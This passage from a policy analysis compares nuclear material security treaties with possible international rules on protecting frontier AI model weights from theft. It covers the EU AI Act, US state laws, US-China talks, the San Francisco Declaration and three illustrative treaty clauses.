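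Some frameworks have used RAND's security levels. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework recommended protection roughly in line with SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on what a model could do. This is more precise than any of the laws, but a company can easily change its own recommendations, and Google DeepMind had replaced that version by September 2025. Where SB 53 applies, a developer has to follow its current framework but can still replace it with a weaker one.

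DeepSeek has since published its own risk report. According to the Bulgarian news article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, it may stop releasing the weights of models at or beyond the frontier in a dangerous field unless an internal analysis finds a margin of safety. The report concerns DeepSeek's own release decisions, but it also matters for security, because a developer that used to give its weights away had little reason to build strong defences around them.

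In September 2026 six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House. The Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves, with internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An auditor could in principle examine how a company protects its weights. But the accord is not legally enforceable, and press accounts mention no specific level of protection.

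| Rule | Binding on companies? | Level of protection | Who checks | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | "Adequate" | The Commission | No required security report |
| European Code of Practice | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with Article 55 | Set by the company, with a minimum list of attackers | The AI Office, through reports | A summary, where needed to deal with the risks |
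| California's SB 53 | Yes | Set by the company | The attorney general | The framework, with some details removed |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | Set by the company | A state office and the attorney general | The framework, with some details removed |
| Company frameworks | Only where a law such as SB 53 enforces them | Sometimes one of RAND's levels | Mainly the company | Usually the framework, not how well the defences work |
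| White House accord | No | None reported | An outside auditor | No audit results so far |

### National security exclusions

The EU's AI Act leaves national security to member states. It does not apply to AI systems that a government or company uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe, a separate organisation of 46 European countries, included a similar exception in its AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024. Governments that join need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence.

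These exclusions resemble the Amendment's exclusion for military material, but they may work differently. Warheads and civilian plutonium are usually kept in separate places, whereas the same weights can run a commercial chatbot and a military planning system. The European exclusion covers only exclusive military or national security use, so a company that sells a model to the public should keep its duties even if an army also uses the model. A laboratory that builds a model only for an intelligence agency could be exempt, even though that model's weights might be the most valuable.

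National security law can also limit what the AI Office learns about a commercial model. If the US government classified how an American company protects its weights, the company could remove that information from its European report. Governments that take the threat from foreign spies more seriously are more likely to want such secrecy. Reaching SL5 would make this problem worse, since RAND expected companies to need help from national security agencies, which do not usually share their methods with foreign regulators.

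The Council of Europe's convention is the closest thing to an international treaty in this field, and countries outside Europe can join it. But its subject is human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It calls for governments to promote reliable AI systems and mentions security requirements as one way to do so, but does not require anyone to protect weights from theft. No binding worldwide rule on weight security appears to exist. The AI Act has the widest reach of current laws because it applies to companies anywhere that offer their models in the EU, but a developer that stays out of the European market can ignore it.

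## Whether governments would accept binding international rules on AI weights

Governments accepted a treaty duty to have an "appropriate" system for guarding plutonium, so they might well accept a similar duty for frontier AI weights. The nuclear record is a weaker guide to whether they would accept stricter rules, because the likely thieves of weights are different from those of plutonium and the theft leaves different traces.

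### How weights differ from plutonium

Nuclear security guidance mainly concerns theft by non-state actors, but a leading suspect in a theft of AI weights is another state, which might be a party to the same treaty. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* says that American AI companies are asking Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against threats that include Chinese theft of their models.

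The Convention requires its parties to make nuclear theft a crime and to help each other recover stolen material, on the assumption that they want the thieves caught. A government whose intelligence service had copied a model would be unlikely to help the victim prosecute the officers responsible. A treaty on weights would therefore need a promise not to steal them as well as a duty to protect them. That promise would be very hard to check, because the accused government could deny the theft and the victim might have to expose its intelligence sources to prove it.

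Copying AI weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector cannot detect a theft by counting, as a safeguards inspector can with plutonium. An inspector could judge how well a company guards its weights, and perhaps look for suspicious transfers in its records, but a skilled thief may have altered those. Inspectors would therefore mainly be checking security, which governments refused to allow in the nuclear case, and could do very little of the counting that governments accepted.

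A rival can also copy much of what a model does without obtaining its weights. In *distillation*, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a stronger one. Even perfect weight security would not prevent this if the rival could query the stronger model.

Private companies hold most frontier weights, but governments can pass treaty duties on to them through national law, as they do with nuclear licence holders. A company also has a stronger motive to protect its weights than the operator of a plutonium store has to protect its plutonium, because a thief could use the weights to compete with the company. But the company would bear little of the damage if a criminal used stolen weights to attack hospitals abroad, so it would still tend to spend less on security than other countries would like.

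Few countries host frontier developers. In November 2026 Trump told reporters that the United States led in AI and China came second, and suggested that no other country was close (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). If that is roughly right, a treaty between those two governments could cover most of the world's frontier weights, but either could make a treaty nearly worthless by staying out. The Amendment, by contrast, needed ratification by two-thirds of the Convention's parties.

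The last difference is that stolen weights may lose their value much faster than stolen plutonium, which would still work in a bomb decades later. The advantage from stolen weights may last only months, because other developers publish models that are nearly as good. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. A wider comparison in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind American ones across dozens of tests. These gaps are different, but they overlap considerably because most capable open-weight models are Chinese.

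The Amendment took almost eleven years to enter into force. If a treaty on weights took that long and open models stayed only a few months behind closed ones, anyone could by then download a better model than any the negotiators had set out to protect. The treaty would have to protect whichever models were newest at the time. A lead of a few months can still be worth protecting, since software companies could use it to fix the flaws a new model finds before criminals have an equally capable one. The lead would grow if more Chinese developers stopped publishing their best weights, as Alibaba did with its latest Qwen model.

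### The nuclear objections, applied to weights

No government appears to have published objections to a treaty on weight security, probably because nobody has formally proposed one. Any claim about how the six nuclear objections would apply to AI weights is therefore an inference.

Secrecy is a stronger objection to inspecting AI companies than to inspecting nuclear sites. A nuclear inspector who memorises the layout of a vault has not taken any material, and any thief he tells must still get past the guards. An inspector at an AI company could leave with valuable research secrets in his head. He might also notice a weakness that hackers could exploit from another continent, and he might report to the government that employs those hackers. Secrecy is a weaker reason for refusing to disclose anything, because RAND's lists of security measures are already public and a government could confirm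 that its companies apply the basic ones without telling a thief much.

Control over police and armed force matters less for AI weights than for nuclear material, at least at first. Company engineers run most of the defences, and voters are unlikely to feel as strongly about a foreign rule on encryption as about one on when guards may shoot. Control would matter more at RAND's top security level, SL5, where companies would probably need help from national security agencies, which governments protect at least as closely as their police.

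The argument that every country faces different threats is much weaker for AI weights. A hacker can attack data centres in Texas and Norway from the same desk, and good policing in Norway will not prevent it. The danger depends more on what a model can do than on where its weights are, which favours a common rule with stricter protection for more capable models. Some local differences remain, such as whether a country's own intelligence service might take the weights.

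Expense is a weaker objection to binding rules on AI weights than to binding rules on nuclear security, because frontier developers can afford guards and encryption more easily than a poor country with one research reactor can. Delay is a stronger objection. Isolated networks and supervised access slow researchers down, and American officials have treated delay as a danger in itself. 80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts". A government that believed this would resist any rule that delayed its own companies unless it was sure that its rival's companies were losing as much time. It could hardly be sure without inspections, which concerns about secrecy make harder to accept.

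The military objection is also stronger for AI weights than for nuclear material. Nuclear negotiators could exclude warhead stockpiles and still have plenty of civilian plutonium to regulate. Armies can use the same weights as commercial customers, so a broad exclusion for military use could remove the most capable models from the treaty. Because there are so few frontier developers, even one or two such exclusions would leave a large gap.

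The objection that binding rules would restrict peaceful use may become the hardest to answer. Many countries get close to the frontier only by downloading weights that others have published, and the Manhattan Institute calls Chinese laboratories the global default for such models. Roytburg (2026) writes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Beijing is courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. Countries that rely on published weights would see a treaty that discouraged publication as an attempt to cut them off.

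Negotiators could exempt published weights, as the European Code of Practice largely does. That would calm the fear, but a developer could then escape every security duty by releasing its model to everyone, including the criminals the treaty was supposed to stop. The alternative is to restrict publication, and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether governments could carry out a ban on open-weight models at all.

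### What Washington, Beijing and others have said

The American position is hard to summarise, partly because Trump has stated it in different ways. Around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (His administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.) He also told a Fox News correspondent that he and Xi Jinping wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if these would destroy "trillions of dollars of value", as Frudd reports. A light treaty could fit the second remark, but an international body with power over American companies would conflict with the first.

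Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the lead American official on relations with China, has said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. Someone who reasons this way should care a great deal about weight security, because a single theft could wipe out the lead. But he would not necessarily want a treaty, since Washington can tighten security at its own companies without Beijing's consent. (This is an inference from his argument, not something he has said.)

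Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. One Democratic representative, Yassamin Ansari, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. But a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so it would require support from both parties.

China's leaders talk more readily about cooperation. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In July, China launched the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). According to The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, its 37 members are mostly developing countries and include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia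 and Malaysia. China would probably prefer to negotiate in a body like this, where the United States and its allies cannot set the terms among themselves.

The European Union has expressed its position mainly through law that requires companies to protect their most capable models adequately. Smaller countries often avoid choosing between the United States and China. Australia and Singapore signed an American-led declaration on protecting AI technology. Within days, Australia agreed to a dialogue with Beijing on AI safety and governance, and Singapore's prime minister highlighted practical AI cooperation with China. Kazakhstan belongs to both the American-led coalition and WAICO.

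#### The US-China dialogue

In September 2026 the United States and China held a dialogue on AI within their trade talks for the first time, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's state visit to Washington that month, both governments announced that they had set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and would create a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical apart from what they call the technology. The quoted passages do not mention weights or theft, or define an incident. The next exchange was due by November.

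On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Governments can share testing methods fairly safely, but sharing methods for protecting weights is riskier because the other side may be trying to gain access to those weights.

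Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The main result on AI, as Bessent described it the next day, was an agreement that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Press accounts of the meeting report no commitment on securing AI weights, and they leave it unclear whether officials held the separate exchange due that month.

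The incident channel could still be useful for weights. If a criminal group stole a dangerous model in California and ran it on servers in China, an early warning might help the Chinese police shut it down. The channel would be of little use if American officials thought the Chinese government had the weights.

### The San Francisco Declaration and other proposals

The closest thing to an international text on the theft of AI weights is the San Francisco Declaration, which ten governments signed on 15 November 2026. It comes from Pax Silica, a coalition that the United States formed in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips and AI. The signatories were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India, Australia, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The European Union did not sign, though it belongs to the coalition, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise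 of Pax Silica*.

The declaration in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) concerns "sensitive technologies" essential to AI supply chains, including software and knowledge whose "theft, illicit transfer, or acquisition by hostile actors" would give a meaningful military or intelligence advantage. Frontier weights seem to fit this description, although the declaration does not mention them. The signatories affirm that protecting such technologies is "a shared endeavor" and that each participant's security benefits from "the vigilance of all".

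The declaration goes a little further than the Nuclear Security Fundamentals in treating protection as a common task from the start. The Fundamentals say only that one state's security "might depend on" how well others protect their material, and they place responsibility entirely with the state. But the declaration is much less demanding. It doesn't tell governments to pass a law, name an authority or meet a level of security, and it provides for no reports or visits. It includes plans for working groups, including one on AI security and resilience, which could write something more specific.

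China's reaction suggests that the declaration would be hard to turn into a worldwide rule. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accuses the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" in the name of security and of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain". Developing countries raised much the same complaint about nuclear export controls. The declaration is partly open to this criticism, since the ten governments protect technology from "hostile actors" without saying how a country outside the coalition could show that it is not one.

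Two other proposals could help with parts of a treaty. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. If they are right, the main obstacle to inspection is more political than technical, although checking how a company trains or releases a model differs from checking whether a spy could steal it.

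The Manhattan Institute proposes that the United States give AI companies the antitrust protection they want if they publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. In an international version, countries that host frontier developers would promise to protect the newest weights and release safer, older models to everyone else, which might ease the fear of restrictions. The NPT similarly promises access to peaceful nuclear technology to states that give up nuclear weapons and accept safeguards. The drafts of the Convention and the Amendment offered no such guarantee in return for inspection of physical protection. Extending the institute's proposal to a treaty is speculative, because the institute wants American models to beat Chinese ones.

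### Why governments might still agree

Washington and Beijing both have reason to keep dangerous models away from criminals. The Chinese commerce ministry's draft ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure suggests Beijing does not want them to circulate freely, though it may also want to keep an advantage. Rivalry does not rule out a common rule against theft. In 1977, when the United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of warheads aimed at the other, both asked for a convention that covered more than international transport.

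If both powers promised to protect their weights, each would also gain some protection against criminals who stole a model from the other. Nuclear security mostly lacked this kind of mutual benefit. The benefit shrinks if criminals can download an open model of similar strength six months later.

The United States can put pressure on other countries by controlling exports of the chips they need. A rule of 16 November 2026 requires licences to ship certain advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies based in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Washington could add security conditions for any data centre that uses the chips to store or run frontier weights. American nuclear supply agreements already include the IAEA's recommendations as conditions of supply. The chip conditions would bind the buyer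 without a worldwide treaty.

This pressure works best on countries that want American chips and have no frontier developer of their own. Three of the five countries named in the rule (Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia) belong to the Chinese-led WAICO, so heavy conditions might push them towards Chinese suppliers once those suppliers have enough chips to sell. Singapore still needs licences despite signing the San Francisco Declaration a day earlier, so joining brought it little reward. China is trying to reduce its reliance on American chips. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips they could buy under licence because they were building their own, though he thought they were probably many years behind.

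Access to the European market is a second source of pressure. The AI Act is also a precedent for binding rules among states, because it subjects all 27 EU members to one rule on protecting models, which a common authority enforces. Euratom is the nuclear parallel, since its safety standards bind its members while the IAEA's generally do not. In both cases, governments gave a European institution powers that they have not given to a worldwide one.

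The Act is a weaker precedent than it looks because most of the companies that have to protect frontier weights under it are American, so European governments mainly accepted a burden on other countries' companies. It does show that American companies will describe their security to a foreign regulator when they have enough customers to lose, but not that the American government would promise another government to make them do so.

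### Three possible treaty clauses

The three clauses below are invented for illustration, and each adds to the one above it. The judgements about who would accept them are inferences from the nuclear record and from governments' recent statements.

| Clause | Possible wording | Closest nuclear outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate measures | "Each party shall take appropriate measures to protect frontier model weights under its jurisdiction from theft." | The 2005 Amendment, which governments adopted |
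| Named level | "Each party shall ensure that its developers protect these weights to at least SL3, as defined in the annex." | The binding minimum in the American draft of 1998, which governments rejected |
| Named level with inspection | "Each party shall admit international inspectors to verify that its developers meet this level." | Mandatory oversight, which the experts of 2001 ruled out |

#### Appropriate measures

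Most governments could probably accept this clause. The European Union could cite the AI Act, and the United States could cite the laws passed by California, New York and Illinois. China would have to show that it had some rule of its own, but that rule could be as brief as China chose. A country without a frontier developer would have to do almost nothing.

Companies that already spend heavily on security would gain a little if foreign competitors had to do the same. Officials who want a national law would gain more, because they could tell their legislature that a treaty required it. Experts from developing countries made this argument for a nuclear treaty in the talks that led to the 2001 report.

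Governments would object mainly to the scope of the clause. China and many developing countries would want an exemption for published weights, and the military powers would want one for national security. Some governments would probably ask, as Pakistan did in 2005, for a promise that nobody would use the treaty to deny them technology. Trump might object to any treaty on principle, but American negotiators could describe this one as requiring what American companies already do.

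A government with no rule at all would breach the clause, but the clause would not stop a government from protecting its own companies' weights while stealing others'. Another clause could prohibit stealing, but the parties would still have no agreed way to establish who had broken it.

#### A named security level

SL3 is meant to stop roughly the same criminals and insiders as the European Code's minimum, so companies that follow the Code would not have to change everything, though they might have to add a second independent layer of security. Requiring SL3 would mostly benefit people whom criminals might otherwise harm with stolen weights. Many of them live in countries that have no say over how a Californian company runs its servers.

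Governments would face the problem that prevented the binding use of INFCIRC/225. An annex that copied RAND's 2024 description would soon be out of date, while one that referred to whatever RAND published next would let a private research organisation change a state's legal duties. An opt-out system like the one in international aviation could avoid this problem, but it might still be slow for a field in which a lead lasts six months.

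Governments would also disagree about which security level to require. American companies worry about foreign intelligence agencies, and SL3 is not meant to stop the best of them. SL5 is, but RAND judged in 2024 that companies could not yet reach it. A government that was stealing weights, or wanted to keep the option, would have an unstated reason to oppose anything above SL3. It could accept SL3, which would stop criminals but not its own hackers. SL3 is therefore easier to negotiate than SL4 or SL5, but less valuable to the country with the most to lose.

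In the late 1990s the United States pressed for a binding minimum security standard for nuclear material, and European allies with large plutonium stocks resisted. American companies now hold many of the most valuable AI weights, so the burden of a binding rule would fall heavily on them, and Washington may resist it as those allies did. It would also have no way of knowing whether Chinese developers had reached SL3.

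A group of allies, without China, is more likely to agree on a named security level than governments worldwide are to adopt one by treaty. The Pax Silica working group on security could agree on the level, and the United States could make it a condition of chip licences. The result would resemble the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines and the supply agreements behind them, which bind customers more effectively than they bind suppliers.

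#### A named level with foreign inspection

Countries without frontier developers would gain the most from inspection, because they could learn whether a company had the defences it claimed without having to open any laboratories of their own. The two countries that host most frontier developers would have to admit the inspectors, and both would probably refuse. The few governments with separated plutonium would have been in the same position if anyone had proposed inspecting how they guarded it.

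A treaty could reduce the risk by letting the host reject inspectors of certain nationalities, cover screens, and keep inspectors away from research staff, much as managed access does in chemical plants. These measures protect research secrets reasonably well, but not the defences, because those are what the inspectors have come to see. If inspectors may not look closely at a company's access controls, they can confirm only that it has some.

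The Shenzhen meeting is a bad sign for this clause. Trump and Xi could agree orally that a human should take part in major military decisions, but neither government has said how the other could check compliance. Inspecting their most valuable companies would require far more trust. However, the dialogue is only a few months old, and allies also objected sharply to inspection at the start of American safeguards diplomacy in the 1960s.

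Governments might more readily accept a version without foreign visitors. An independent auditor from the host country would check each developer, give the full report to that country's government, and let other governments see a short summary. Aviation audits divide information in a similar way, although their auditors come from an international body. Parts of the arrangement already exist: the technology companies that signed the White House accord in September have promised to accept outside auditors, and the European AI Office reads developers' confidential security reports. Other governments would have to trust an auditor they had not chosen, but the summary would still give them more than they are guaranteed in nuclear security, where a state may keep an advisory mission's entire report to itself.
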